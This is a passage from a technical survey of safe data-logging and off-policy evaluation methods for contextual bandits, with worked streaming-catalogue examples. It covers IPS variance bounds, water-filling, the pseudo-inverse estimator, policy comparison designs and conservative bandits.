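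For a single log, the learned policy's loss is at most λS plus a term that shrinks as 1/(λn) and depends on how far the best policy is from the analyst's starting policy. S is the average, over contexts and the best policy's actions, of the expected squared reward divided by the logging probability. With the best choice of λ, the bound is proportional to √(S/n). The bound doesn't depend on the logging probabilities of actions that the best policy never takes.

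In the three-item example, the podcast is the best item, with a rate of 0.5. Water-filling raises its logging probability from 0.1 under the production policy to 0.26, so S falls from 5 to 1.9 and the platform needs 2.6 times fewer visits for the same bound. If the rates are instead 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the audiobook is the best item, and π0 already gives it the highest probability. Water-filling then lowers that probability from 0.6 to 0.48, and the platform needs 25% more visits than under π0.

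Minimising g still makes sense for a platform that has no idea which item is best, because g is the largest value that 1/πe(a) can take for the best item. This protects the platform against the worst case but leaves it worse off whenever π0 was already right.

Knowledge of the rewards also changes which design is best for IPS itself. Douglas and colleagues consider a platform that knows the reward rates but not which policy it will evaluate. The best design makes the variance equal for every single-item policy, which leads to

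πe(a) = r̄(a)/(c + r̄(a)²),

with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. For rates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, this gives about (0.455, 0.225, 0.320). The worst-case variance per visit falls from 1.25 under uniform logging to 0.85, even though g rises from 3 to 4.4. The expected reward also rises, from 0.33 to 0.37 per visit.

This happens because an unrewarded visit contributes zero to an IPS estimate, so items with low reward rates produce less variance. The effect is partly specific to IPS, since an estimator that first subtracts a predicted reward from each observed reward would favour items with unpredictable rewards instead.

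### The pseudo-inverse estimator

IPS also makes no use of features. If the linear reward model holds, the analyst can use the pseudo-inverse estimator, which Zhu and Kveton take from earlier work by Swaminathan and colleagues on recommending several items at once. Using m(π) for a policy's average feature vector, and G(πe) for the matrix that records how often each feature appears in the log, the estimate with a single context is

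V̂(π) = (1/n) Σt rt · m(π)ᵀ G(πe)⁻¹ at.

With several contexts, m and G depend on the context of each visit.

The estimator is unbiased under the linear model. The expected value of reward times features is Σa πe(a) a aᵀθ = G(πe)θ, and multiplying it by m(π)ᵀG(πe)⁻¹ gives m(π)ᵀθ, which is V(π). When every item has its own feature, the weight m(π)ᵀG(πe)⁻¹a reduces to π(a)/πe(a), and the estimator is IPS.

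The earlier log, which splits visits equally between the podcast and the playlist, can be used to evaluate a policy that always shows the music podcast, which is half speech and half music. Since G(πe) is half the identity matrix, every visit gets weight 1, and the estimate is the average logged reward. With rates of 0.5 for the podcast and 0.2 for the playlist, the estimate converges to 0.35, the value the linear model predicts.

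Estimating an item more extreme than those in the log takes more data. If the log instead splits visits between the music podcast and the playlist, and the target policy always shows the podcast, the weights are 4 and −2. The expected estimate is ½ × 4 × 0.35 − ½ × 2 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is correct, but it is the difference between two noisy quantities. This design has g = 10, compared with 2 for the previous one.

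Zhu and Kveton show that no weight is larger than g in absolute value, and they derive a guarantee similar to the one for IPS. The loss of the policy chosen from the log is at most

6g √(d|X| log(n/(δ min{1, √λ*}))/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where λ* is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of G(πe) in any context. In each context, they cover the possible average feature vectors with a fine grid and require the estimate to be accurate at every grid point. The number of points grows exponentially with d, which puts the factor of d under the square root.

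For a finite catalogue, this factor may be unnecessary. The estimate is still a weighted average of the estimates for single-item policies, so the argument used for IPS applies here, with log K in place of d log n. In the earlier example of 1.9 million page layouts made from 20 items and five slots, a feature for each combination of item and slot gives d = 100. At n = 10,000, d log n is then about 920, while log K is about 14.

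One step of the proof also needs a larger constant. Since weights can be negative, a visit's contribution can lie between −g and g, twice the range Zhu and Kveton use. Correcting this doesn't change how the bound depends on g, d or n.

As with IPS, the variance grows more slowly than you would expect from the bound. The variance of one visit's contribution is at most m(π)ᵀG(πe)⁻¹m(π), which is at most g. In the earlier catalogue of 100 items with four features, an accurate linear model lowers the smallest g from 100 to 4. With 10,000 visits, this reduces the Bernstein bound for any one policy from 0.28 to about 0.055.

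### Zhu and Kveton's synthetic experiments

Zhu and Kveton tested whether lower widths lead to better choices on randomly generated problems. Each problem had 100 actions, with features drawn at random from the unit sphere in d dimensions, and a random production policy. The possible weights θ formed a ball of radius 1 around a random centre whose coordinates were between 1 and 2. Their main setting was d = 4 and α = 0.9. They also varied d and α separately, with 50 problems for each setting.

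They compared three logging policies: the safe linear design, the G-optimal design without a safety constraint, and the plain mixture. For each, they measured:

- the design width, √g;
- the safety violation, the largest amount by which the required reward exceeds the logging policy's reward for any θ in the ball (a positive value means the policy is unsafe);
- the off-policy gap, the reward lost by choosing an action from the log.

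Each simulation run drew a true θ from the ball and generated 10d observations with noise of variance 1. It then fitted θ by maximum likelihood, picked the action with the highest predicted reward, and compared that action's true reward with the best action's. The measured gap is the average over 1,000 runs. Under the G-optimal design, 10d observations give every action's predicted reward a standard error of at most √(d/(10d)) ≈ 0.32, whatever d is.

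| Logging policy | Width | Safety | Off-policy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-optimal | Lowest | Often unsafe | Lowest |
| Safe design | Between the two | Safe | Between the two |
| Plain mixture | Highest | Safe | Highest |

The safe design came close to the G-optimal design when d was large or α was small. Across the experiments, designs with lower widths also had lower gaps, which supports using g as the objective. Zhu and Kveton show the sizes of these differences only in charts.

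The experiment tests the width more directly than it tests the bounds, because it has no contexts and the analyst picks one action with a fitted linear model, without using IPS or the pseudo-inverse estimator. None of the experiments test water-filling.

Zhu and Kveton also report that the plain mixture was always safe, which is hard to reconcile with the description of the problems. If features come from the whole sphere, many actions have negative expected rewards. The mixture is then safe only if uniform logging has a non-negative expected reward for every θ in the ball, and this would fail in many of the problems. The results would make sense if all the features were non-negative, because no θ in the ball has a negative coordinate.

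### Handwritten digits as actions

Zhu and Kveton ran a second set of experiments on MNIST, a public collection of images of handwritten digits. They chose one digit at random and gave its images a reward of 1 and all others a reward of 0. They fitted a linear regression from pixels to rewards and used the fitted weights and their uncertainty to define the ellipsoid. The actions were 100 random images, and the production policy was again random. They repeated this 50 times.

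The G-optimal design had slightly lower widths and gaps than the safe design, but it could violate the safety constraint by a large margin. The safe design never violated it. The plain mixture was also safe but had the highest widths and gaps. The pattern held when Zhu and Kveton varied α, and they suggest that satisfying the constraint may sacrifice little with real-world data.

That conclusion depends heavily on the production policy. Policies drawn at random earn, on average, exactly as much as uniform logging, so exploring loses little reward. A real production policy favours actions with high rewards. About ten of the 100 images would show the rewarded digit, so uniform logging earns about 0.1 per visit. If π0 chose those images 90% of the time, uniform logging would earn only about 11% as much as π0, and the safe design would have to stay much closer to π0.

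The features may not help much in this experiment either. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Unless Zhu and Kveton reduced that number first, 100 random images are almost certainly linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others. The variance factor is then the same as for unrelated actions, and the G-optimal design is uniform logging, with a width of 10.

### The missing comparison with a tuned mixture

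In both sets of experiments, the mixture follows π0 with probability exactly α, even when the safety constraint would allow more exploration. Part of the safe design's advantage may therefore come from exploring as much as the constraint allows, which a tuned mixture would also do.

In the two-action example from the linear model, the plain mixture has a width of 2.085 and the safe design has a width of 1.74. Tuning the mixture without any knowledge of rewards reduces its width to 1.89, which is more than half of the reduction that the safe design achieves. If the platform also used the ellipsoid to tune the mixture, it would match the safe design exactly, because with two actions every policy between π0 and uniform logging is a mixture of those two policies.

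With 100 actions, simple tuning would help less. If the actions are unrelated, the production policy is random and α = 0.9, the plain mixture typically has a width of about 30, and tuning it without reward knowledge reduces this only to about 27. Water-filling gives about 15, and uniform logging gives 10. So simple tuning probably wouldn't explain most of the advantage on MNIST, but water-filling might. A mixture tuned with the ellipsoid might also do well, because uniform logging would often be safe or nearly safe when the production policy is random.

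### Recent evidence with many actions

Haddouche and Sakhi's results suggest that even the log with the smallest possible g can be a poor basis for learning when there are many actions. Their experiments turned image classification into a decision problem in which the context is an image and the action is a label. The correct label earns a reward with probability 0.8, and any other label earns one with probability 0.2. They used two datasets, MNIST with 10 labels and CIFAR100 with 100.

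They began with uniform logging and kept the total number of interactions fixed. In one version, they collected all the data in a single log. In the others, they divided the interactions into several deployments, each using a policy learned from all the data so far. The table gives the expected reward of the final policy under the better of their two algorithms.

| Deployments | MNIST | CIFAR100 |
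|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform log only) | 0.678 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 0.766 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.791 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.789 | 0.558 |

Choosing CIFAR100 labels at random would earn 0.206, so the policy learned from the uniform log was barely better than guessing. With 100 deployments, the final policy chose the correct label about 60% of the time. The uniform logging policy chooses a wrong label in 99% of interactions, while later deployments mostly choose labels that have done well for similar images.

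This test doesn't isolate the effect of logging, because the smoothing parameter λ changed along with the logging policy. Haddouche and Sakhi set λ according to the number of interactions per deployment. The test also had no safety constraint and started from an uninformed policy. A production policy that already favours good actions would probably produce a better first log.

Sometimes the data are adequate but training a policy on them is difficult. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, argues that optimisation is a bigger obstacle than estimation error when there are many actions. Suppose a rewarded action had logging probability 0.01, but training has reduced its probability under the new policy to 0.0001. If the policy computes action probabilities by applying a softmax to scores, the derivative of this action's IPS term with respect to its score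 is only about 0.01, so training gets little signal to raise the action's probability again.

Aouali instead recommends maximising a weighted log-likelihood, which is like training a classifier to predict the logged actions, with some visits counting more than others. The logarithm of the action's probability changes at a rate close to 1 in the same situation. This approach consistently outperformed more sophisticated value estimators on datasets with up to a million actions. A platform that collects better data but trains its policy on a plain IPS objective could therefore miss much of the benefit of that data.

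Aouali also develops a method that shares information between actions through a common hidden structure. Its guarantee doesn't require the log to include every action, and its advantage over fitting each action separately grows with the number of actions. As with the linear model, a platform that trusts such a structure has less reason to minimise the largest value of 1/πe(a).

### Evidence from live platforms

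A limited search found no published case of a platform deploying a logging policy optimised in any of these ways. The random traffic at Yahoo! and Kuaishou, for example, was uniform.

Recent research on optimised logging also relies on simulations. Douglas and colleagues, who include a researcher at Spotify, simulated catalogues of up to 100,000 items. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (Gupta and Maji, 2026) optimises the logging policy for comparing two known policies, and also tests it in simulation. Simulations can confirm the mathematics and compare designs under known rewards, but they can't show how much reward a real platform would lose or whether its engineers could record the logging probabilities accurately.

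To directly compare two logging policies with the same α, such as the plain mixture and water-filling, a platform could assign users to them at random, learn a new policy from each log by the same method, and compare the learned policies in an A/B test. If the learned policies had streaming rates of 0.30 and 0.31, the A/B test would need about 33,000 visits per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, one learned policy might be better only because of chance variation in the logged data. To find out which logging policy is better, the platform would have to repeat the whole experiment several times or run it on many separate parts of its service.

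## Collecting data to evaluate or compare a named candidate policy

Analysts often have a candidate policy π1 before collecting any data, and want to know whether it would beat the production policy π0. To find out, they need data only on actions that the two policies choose with different probabilities. An item that both policies show half the time adds the same amount to both values, so its streaming rate doesn't affect which is better.

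In *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, Wan, Kveton and Song (2022) look for the safe logging policy whose data gives the most precise estimate of the difference V(π1) − V(π0). As in Zhu and Kveton's work, the logging policy stays fixed and must earn at least a fraction α of the baseline's reward.

### The variance of an estimated difference

Write Δ(a) = π1(a) − π0(a) for the change in an action's probability. Subtracting the IPS estimate for π0 from the one for π1 gives

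D̂ = (1/n) Σt [Δ(at)/πe(at)] · rt.

The terms are independent, so the variance of D̂ is the variance of one term divided by n. The expected square of one term is the sum over actions of πe(a) · [Δ(a)/πe(a)]² times the expected squared reward. One factor of πe(a) cancels. The expected squared reward is r̄(a)² + σ(a)², where σ(a)² is the variance of individual rewards for that action. Subtracting the square of the mean gives

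n · Var(D̂) = Σa [Δ(a)²/πe(a)] · [r̄(a)² + σ(a)²] − [V(π1) − V(π0)]².

The last term doesn't depend on πe, but the platform doesn't know r̄ or σ either. Wan and colleagues replace them with upper bounds that are the same for every action, which leaves a surrogate objective:

minimise Σa Δ(a)²/πe(a).

Without a safety constraint, the solution makes πe(a) proportional to |Δ(a)|. If the platform knows nothing about rewards, safety again requires πe(a) ≥ α π0(a) for every action. Actions above their floors must still have probabilities proportional to |Δ(a)|, since otherwise moving a little probability between two of them would lower the sum. The best safe design is therefore

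πe(a) = max{α π0(a), c |Δ(a)|},

with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. With several contexts, the platform can solve this separately in each one as it arrives, without knowing how common the context is.

### A three-item comparison

In Wan and colleagues' example, the probabilities of showing three items, here called podcast, playlist and audiobook, are (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) under π0 and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) under π1. The difference Δ = π1 − π0 is (−0.3, 0.3, 0), where the last entry is zero because the audiobook has the same probability under both policies.

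At α = 0.5, the floors are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.25. The audiobook stays at its floor and the other two items share the remaining 0.75 equally, which gives (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). The surrogate is 0.09/0.375 + 0.09/0.375 = 0.48.

Suppose the true streaming rates are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, so π0 has an average reward of 0.37 per visit and π1 has 0.43. The last column shows roughly how many visits a one-sided test at the 5% level needs for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

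| Logging policy | Probabilities | Surrogate | Guaranteed share of baseline reward | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | 1.125 | 100% | 883 |
| Equal mixture of π0 and π1 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.72 | 63% | 488 |
| Water-filling | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.54 | 67% | 365 |
| Task-specific | (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) | 0.48 | 50% | 324 |
| No safety constraint | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.36 | 0% | 241 |

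The equal mixture shows each item as often as an A/B test with half the visitors in each group. But comparing the two groups' average rewards would take about 1,640 visits instead of 488. Half the visitors in each group see the audiobook, and chance differences in how many of them stream it add noise to the comparison. The weights Δ(a)/πe(a) remove this noise because the audiobook's weight is zero.

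The task-specific design beats water-filling here partly because it is riskier. If α were 0.67, the share that uniform logging guarantees, both methods would produce uniform logging, and in this example they also produce the same policy at every higher safety level.

In a large catalogue, the task-specific design and water-filling can differ a lot even at high safety levels. Suppose π0 shows one hit in 20% of visits, never shows a new item, and divides the other 80% equally among 98 items. The candidate policy π1 moves ten percentage points from the hit to the new item and changes nothing else. At α = 0.9, the task-specific design gives all the free probability to the new item, which then appears in 10% of visits, and the surrogate is 0.16. Water-filling spreads the free probability over 99 items, so the new item appears in only 0.8% of visits and the surrogate is 1.26. With water-filling,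 the platform would need about eight times as many visits for the same precision. Even simply following π0 in 90% of visits and π1 in the rest is better than water-filling, with a surrogate of 1.05.

The design does not improve on that mixture when both policies are deterministic and α is at least ½. Wherever the policies disagree, the design gives π0's action its minimum probability, α, and π1's action the rest, as the mixture does.

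### When the surrogate gives the right design

No logging policy is best for every possible set of rewards. If a platform knew in advance that one item's rewards were noisy and another's didn't vary, it would log the noisy item more often. Wan and colleagues instead prove that their design is minimax optimal, meaning it has the smallest worst-case variance of any safe policy.

For any logging policy, the variance is largest when every expected reward is 1 and every action is as noisy as the assumptions allow. The two policies then have equal values, so nothing is subtracted and the variance is a constant times the surrogate. The design that minimises the surrogate therefore minimises the worst-case variance. It also has the lowest average variance if, under the platform's prior beliefs, every action has the same average reward, spread around that average and average noise.

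The worst case, in which every visitor streams whatever they see, is an odd one for a comparison, though, because the policies are then equally good and a platform could tell this from the raw log. D̂ still varies in this case because it depends on how often each item happened to appear.

A small change to the estimator avoids this. Since the probability changes Δ(a) add up to zero, subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the expected value of D̂ unchanged. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the constant is ½, every squared reward becomes ¼, and the variance is exactly

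n · Var(D̂) = ¼ Σa Δ(a)²/πe(a) − [V(π1) − V(π0)]².

The surrogate now gives the best safe design whatever the true rates are. In the three-item example, this also reduces the visits needed under the task-specific design from 324 to 200. Subtracting this constant would be a bad choice for a platform with streaming rates of about 0.02, because the average squared reward would rise from 0.02 to 0.25. Such a platform should subtract a much smaller constant.

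The logging design affects the test's power only through the variance per visit, s², and lower variance gives more power. If the true improvement is D, the chance of detecting it at the 5% level with n visits is about Φ(D√n/s − 1.645), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

### Comparing policies under a linear model

With the linear reward model, the platform can fit the weights θ by least squares and estimate the difference as mΔᵀθ̂, where mΔ = m(π1) − m(π0) is the difference between the policies' average features. Wan and colleagues minimise

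mΔᵀ [n G(πe) + G0]⁻¹ mΔ,

where G0 is the sum of a aᵀ over the rows of any earlier log. Multiplied by the noise variance, this approximates the variance of the estimate, and the approximation improves as n grows. They solve the problem with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm and add safety constraints by the cutting-plane method.

This objective measures uncertainty only in the direction that separates the two policies, whereas the factor g measured the uncertainty of the least certain item. The best log can therefore consist of items that neither policy shows. Suppose π0 always shows the music podcast, with features (½, ½), and π1 always shows the podcast, with features (1, 0). The difference mΔ is (½, −½). Splitting visits equally between these two items gives a variance of 4σ²/n. Splitting them equally between the podcast and the playlist, with features (0, 1), gives σ²/n, so the platform needs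 only a quarter as many visits for the same precision. The difference between the podcast and the playlist is twice as large as the difference the platform wants to measure, so it is easier to detect.

This log is also safe under the model, because it has the same average features as π0. But if the podcast streams at 0.5, the playlist at 0.2 and the music podcast at 0.45, the estimate converges to an improvement of 0.15, although the true improvement is 0.05.

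### How the design performed in experiments

Wan and colleagues tested the design on simulated problems with ten actions and 500 logged visits, and repeated the experiment 2,000 times. Expected rewards were between 0 and 1, and individual rewards had a standard deviation of 3. In each run, a coin toss determined which policy was better. One policy had random preferences, and the other mixed the same preferences with the true rewards.

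Wan and colleagues measured the error of the estimated difference, the power of a 5% test, and how far total expected reward fell short of the safety requirement. Their design had negligible safety losses, and it had lower error and higher power than the two other safe policies, Zhu and Kveton's design and a mixture of π0 and π1. Uniform logging and an even A/B split were slightly more precise when the permitted loss was very small, but they were fairly risky. Without the safety constraint, Wan and colleagues' design was more precise than both. They report the sizes of these differences only in charts.

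The simulation is a weak test of safety. Its prior, as described, was centred on each action's true expected reward, whereas a real platform's prior can be centred on the wrong value. For an action with ten earlier observations, the simulation's estimate would typically be within 0.04 of the truth, while the safety constraint allowed for errors of about 0.55, so the true rewards would almost never fall outside the allowed range.

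They obtained similar results with 30 contexts, and with a linear model of 100 actions and five features. They also ran two experiments on MNIST. In the first, the contexts were 100 images, the actions were the ten possible labels, and the policies were a decision tree and a logistic regression, each trained on 1,000 images. Firms often face a similar situation when they want to compare two models of different types without assuming that either is correct.

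The second experiment followed Zhu and Kveton's MNIST setup, with 100 logged visits. The safety constraint had little effect on power. The safe design had slightly higher power than the unconstrained one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and Wan and colleagues attribute it to the numerical search stopping at slightly different points.

### Measuring the value of one policy

Sometimes analysts want to know the value of π1 itself, not the difference from π0. The same derivation applies with π1(a) in place of Δ(a), so without a safety constraint the platform should minimise

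Σa π1(a)² [r̄(a)² + σ(a)²]/πe(a).

A sum of terms c(a)/πe(a) is smallest when πe(a) is proportional to the square root of c(a). The best log therefore has

πe(a) ∝ π1(a) √(r̄(a)² + σ(a)²),

as Tucker and Joachims (2022), in *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, also show. Wan and colleagues give this formula without the square root. The omission matters, because their version has exactly the same variance as logging under π1 itself. Both policies make the sum equal to Σa π1(a)[r̄(a)² + σ(a)²], so a platform that used the formula as printed would gain no precision from it.

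For rewards of 0 or 1, r̄² + σ² equals r̄, so the best logging policy chooses each action a with probability proportional to π1(a)√r̄(a). Douglas and colleagues derive this result and give an example with two items whose streaming rates are 0.9 and 0.1. If the target policy shows the better item 90% of the time, the weights are 0.9 × √0.9 = 0.854 and 0.1 × √0.1 = 0.032, so the logging policy should show it 96% of the time. If the target policy shows the better item 10% of the time, the weights are 0.095 and 0.285, so the logging policy should show it 25% of the time.

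| | Target favours the better item | Target favours the worse item |
|---|---|---|
| Better item's probability under the target | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Better item's probability in the best log | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Reward per visit under the target | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Reward per visit in the best log | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Variance per visit, logging under the target | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| Variance per visit, best log | 0.112 | 0.112 |

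In both cases, the best logging policy gets more reward than the target policy and gives a more precise estimate of the target's value than running the target would. When the target favours the worse item, running it gives a reward in 18% of visits, and each reward counts as 1. Under the best logging policy, 30% of visits give a reward. Three-quarters of these rewards come from the better item and count as 0.4 each, and the rest count as 1.2 each. The average is still 0.18, but the estimate varies less because it draws on more rewarded visits, most of which count for less.

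Douglas and colleagues prove that the best log never does worse than the target on expected reward or variance. Multiplying the target's probabilities by √r̄(a) moves probability towards items with higher rates, which can't lower the expected reward. The variance can't rise either, because the square of an average of √r̄ is at most the average of r̄. If the target always shows the same item, or all its items have the same rate, the best log is the target.

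A platform that knew every streaming rate exactly could calculate V(π1) without collecting any data. Douglas and colleagues show that if the platform knows the target but nothing about the rates, logging under π1 has the smallest worst-case error. Its variance per visit is V(π1)(1 − V(π1)), which is at most ¼, while the variance under any other logging policy exceeds ¼ for some set of rates. If the target is also unknown, uniform logging is best in the worst case. In practice, platforms usually know something about the rates from models fitted to earlier data.

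### Designing with noisy reward estimates

Replacing the true rates with estimates can make the log worse than running the target policy. Douglas and colleagues simulated 1,000 items and 100 visits, with a target policy that split traffic equally among 30 items. The design was more precise than running the target when the estimates were accurate, but less precise when they were noisy.

The shrinkage they recommend is a weighted average:

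shrunk rate = (1 − w) × prediction + w × context average.

If the predictions have error variance ε² and the true rates vary across items with variance τ², the best weight is w = ε²/(ε² + τ²). The platform can estimate it from an earlier log as

w = 1 − Cov(prediction, reward)/Var(prediction).

Prediction errors add to the variance in the denominator but not to the covariance, as long as the model wasn't trained on the log. For example, if the variance is 0.010 and the covariance is 0.006, then w = 0.4, and a predicted rate of 0.50 in a context with an average of 0.30 becomes 0.42. At w = 1, all the rates in a context are equal and the design is the target policy, so shrinkage limits how far noisy predictions can move the log away from the target.

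In simulations with 1,000 contexts and 1,000 items, the logging policy designed with this rule earned more than the target and had lower error across the noise levels tested. But every simulated context had the same average rate. On a real platform, some users stream far more than others regardless of what they are shown. Because the formula pools all contexts, it would count these differences between users as differences between items and shrink too little. Subtracting each context's average from the predictions and rewards first should help.

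Douglas and colleagues' example, in which 1,000 personalised visits match 100,000 uniform ones, shows both the benefit and the danger of using predictions. The target policy shows the ten best of 10,000 items, which have an average rate of about 0.095. With 100,000 uniform visits, each of those ten items appears about ten times, and the standard error is 0.031. If the personalised log contained exactly the right ten items, 1,000 visits would give a standard error of 0.009, and uniform logging would need about 1.1 million visits to match it.

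But the personalised log only ever includes ten items, chosen using noisy predictions. Missing three of the true ten would make the estimate about 0.028 too low on average, roughly as large an error as the uniform log's, and more data wouldn't reduce it. The settings they give suggest an even larger error, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy they report. Each item's rate is only 1% below that of the item ranked just above it, while the predictions have errors of at least 25%, so the log would probably contain only three to five of the right items.

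A platform may also want to use one log to evaluate several candidates. Douglas and colleagues replace π1(a) in the formula with √E[π1(a)²], where the average weights each candidate by how likely the platform is to evaluate it. Suppose the platform has a 90% chance of evaluating a policy that always shows the podcast and a 10% chance of evaluating one that always shows the playlist. If the two items have equal rates, the best log shows the podcast 75% of the time instead of 90%, because √0.9 is three times √0.1.

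Because some systems can't assign a separate probability to every item, Douglas and colleagues also tried logging policies with a single setting. One such policy divides traffic equally among the k items with the highest predictions. For a target policy that showed 200 items, the best k was 181 in a small simulation and 249 in a large one, so they suggest starting with k equal to the number of items the target shows. A softmax policy, whose probabilities grow exponentially with the predictions, had a mean squared error nearly 50 times that of the equal split in both simulations, even at its best setting.

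### Adding a baseline constraint

Douglas and colleagues' design guarantees at least as much reward as the target policy, but it can earn less than the production policy. They mention that firms want to avoid a bad user experience during logging, but they don't set a minimum reward. In the two-item example, suppose the production policy π0 shows the better item 90% of the time and earns 0.82 per visit, while the target shows it 10% of the time. The logging policy that is best for evaluating the target then earns 0.30 per visit, or 37% of the baseline.

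A platform can add the floors from water-filling to this design:

πe(a) = max{α π0(a), c π1(a)√r̄(a)}.

At α = 0.8, the better item must appear in at least 72% of visits, so the logging policy becomes (0.72, 0.28). This raises the variance per visit from 0.112 to 0.269, so the platform needs about 2.4 times as many visits for the same precision. Running the target policy would give a variance of 0.148, but the floors don't permit it here. Because the floors don't depend on the estimates of r̄, bad estimates only reduce the precision of the result.

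### Adding to an existing log

Most platforms already have a production log. With the plain IPS estimator, this log has no effect on which new logging policy is best, because each row contributes its own independent error. The new data therefore doesn't need to concentrate on whatever the log lacks. In this case, Wan and colleagues use the earlier log only to relax the safety constraint.

Tucker and Joachims get around this by using the balanced estimator, which weights every row by the average logging policy across both logs. If new data make up a share κ of all rows, the denominator of each weight is

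(1 − κ) πold(a) + κ πnew(a).

This estimator never has higher variance than one that weights each row by the policy that produced it. It also remains unbiased when the old log lacks some of the target's actions, as long as the new log includes them. The platform should then choose πnew so that the combined log is as close as possible to the best single log for the target.

Suppose an earlier log has 1,000 visits under π0 = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and the platform can log another 1,000 to evaluate π1 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The platform knows nothing about the rates, so it minimises the sum of π1(a)²/π(a), where π is the combined policy. The audiobook already has 30% of the combined rows from the old log, which is more than the evaluation needs. The platform should therefore show no audiobooks in the new visits, and show the podcast in 83% of them and the playlist in 17%.

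| New 1,000 visits | Combined log | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Production policy again | (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) | 3.92 |
| Best log at α = 0.8: (0.28, 0.24, 0.48) | (0.19, 0.27, 0.54) | 2.25 |
| Target policy | (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) | 1.36 |
| Best log without a safety constraint: (0.83, 0.17, 0) | (0.47, 0.23, 0.30) | 1.19 |

If the platform ran the target policy but weighted each row separately, the sum would be 2.46, which means much of the benefit comes from the estimator. The old log sets a floor of (1 − κ) πold(a) for the combined log, just as the safety constraint sets a floor of α π0(a).

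Tucker and Joachims don't include a safety constraint. They argue that their method will usually improve reward because firms tend to test policies they expect to be better, but this isn't a guarantee. The second row of the table shows the best the platform can do if it adds a safety constraint. Combining logs assumes that streaming rates haven't changed since the earlier log.

Tucker and Joachims prove that there is no upper limit on how much a single new observation can reduce the variance of the estimate, because the old logging policy may have given almost no probability to an action that the target policy often takes. Incorrect estimates of expected squared rewards can make the new data collection less efficient, but they can't bias the estimate.

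### Decisions that take several steps

In many systems, an action also affects what happens next. The first page a visitor sees, for example, determines which items they can choose later. Reinforcement learning studies such problems. A log for evaluating a policy in these problems has to cover later situations as well as immediate rewards.

Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, consider sessions with a limited number of steps, where the platform knows how actions lead from one state to another but not the rewards. They estimate the average reward of each action in each state, then combine these averages to calculate the target policy's value. Ignoring safety, the best log chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to

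π1(a | s) √(σ(s, a)² + Σs′ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′)²),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and M(s′) measures how much that state adds to the uncertainty of the estimate. In the final step, M is the average standard deviation of rewards, weighted by the target's probabilities. The platform can calculate the earlier values by working backwards.

Suppose the target policy opens a podcast page or a music page with equal probability, and the choice itself earns no reward. If M is 0.1 for the podcast page and 0.4 for the music page, the best logging policy opens the music page in 80% of sessions. This formula includes only the noise in rewards, without the r̄² term in the IPS version, because the estimator averages each action's rewards separately.

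The safety constraint requires that, after any number of sessions, the logging policies' total reward is at least a set fraction of what the baseline would have earned. Mukherjee and colleagues first describe an idealised algorithm that knows the reward variances. It keeps a safety budget, which is a cautious estimate of the total earned so far minus the total required. When the budget is negative, it runs the baseline. Otherwise, it explores broadly at first and then uses the best log. It checks the budget only at the start of each session, so one bad session can put the budget below zero before the algorithm switches to the baseline.

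They prove that in some environments even this idealised algorithm can't collect data efficiently without breaking the constraint. Where efficient collection is possible, their practical algorithm learns the variances as it goes, and its extra error compared with the idealised one shrinks roughly as n^(−3/2). The extra error from running the target policy shrinks as 1/n, so four times as much data cuts it by a factor of four, compared with about eight for their algorithm.

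*Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) derives a logging policy that minimises variance under a safety constraint. It proves that the policy's estimates are unbiased and less variable than those from running the target policy, and reports that no other existing method in its experiments both reduced variance substantially and satisfied the constraint. Lower variance can't be guaranteed for every constraint based on a separate production policy, since even the best safe log in the two-item example with floors was less precise than running the target.

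## Exploring adaptively while total reward stays above the baseline

An adaptive algorithm can stop showing an item once thousands of visits have made it clear that few people want it, whereas a fixed logging policy keeps showing it at the same rate. The adaptive algorithm can also move traffic to a good item once the evidence is strong enough, and the extra reward then allows more exploration.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, set up the problem that most later work follows. They imagine a manager who wants to try a learning algorithm on the company's landing page but can't afford to lose more than 10% of revenue at any point along the way. The company has one default action, with an expected reward of r0 per visit, and K alternatives. If at is the action at visit t, the constraint is

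r̄(a1) + r̄(a2) + … + r̄(at) ≥ α t r0 after every visit t.

Wu and colleagues write α for the permitted loss, which is 1 − α in the notation used here.

Within this limit, the algorithm should minimise its regret, which is the reward it loses by not choosing the best action a* from the start:

Regret(T) = T r̄(a*) − [r̄(a1) + … + r̄(aT)].

If the default is an audiobook with a streaming rate of 0.3 and the best item is a podcast with a rate of 0.5, always showing the audiobook gives a regret of 200 over 1,000 visits. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of visits, T, so its average regret per visit shrinks towards zero.

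### The exploration budget

Like Mukherjee and colleagues, Wu and colleagues use a safety budget equal to the expected reward earned so far minus the amount the constraint requires. Each default visit adds (1 − α)r0 to the budget, and each visit to an item that earns nothing uses up αr0. One such visit uses up what nine default visits add at α = 0.9, and what 99 add at α = 0.99.

If the platform always had to assume that untested items earn nothing, it could explore in only 10% of visits at α = 0.9, as with the plain mixture. But as trials of an item accumulate, the lower confidence bound on its rate rises above zero. The platform can then count every trial of that item, including past ones, as earning at least that bound.

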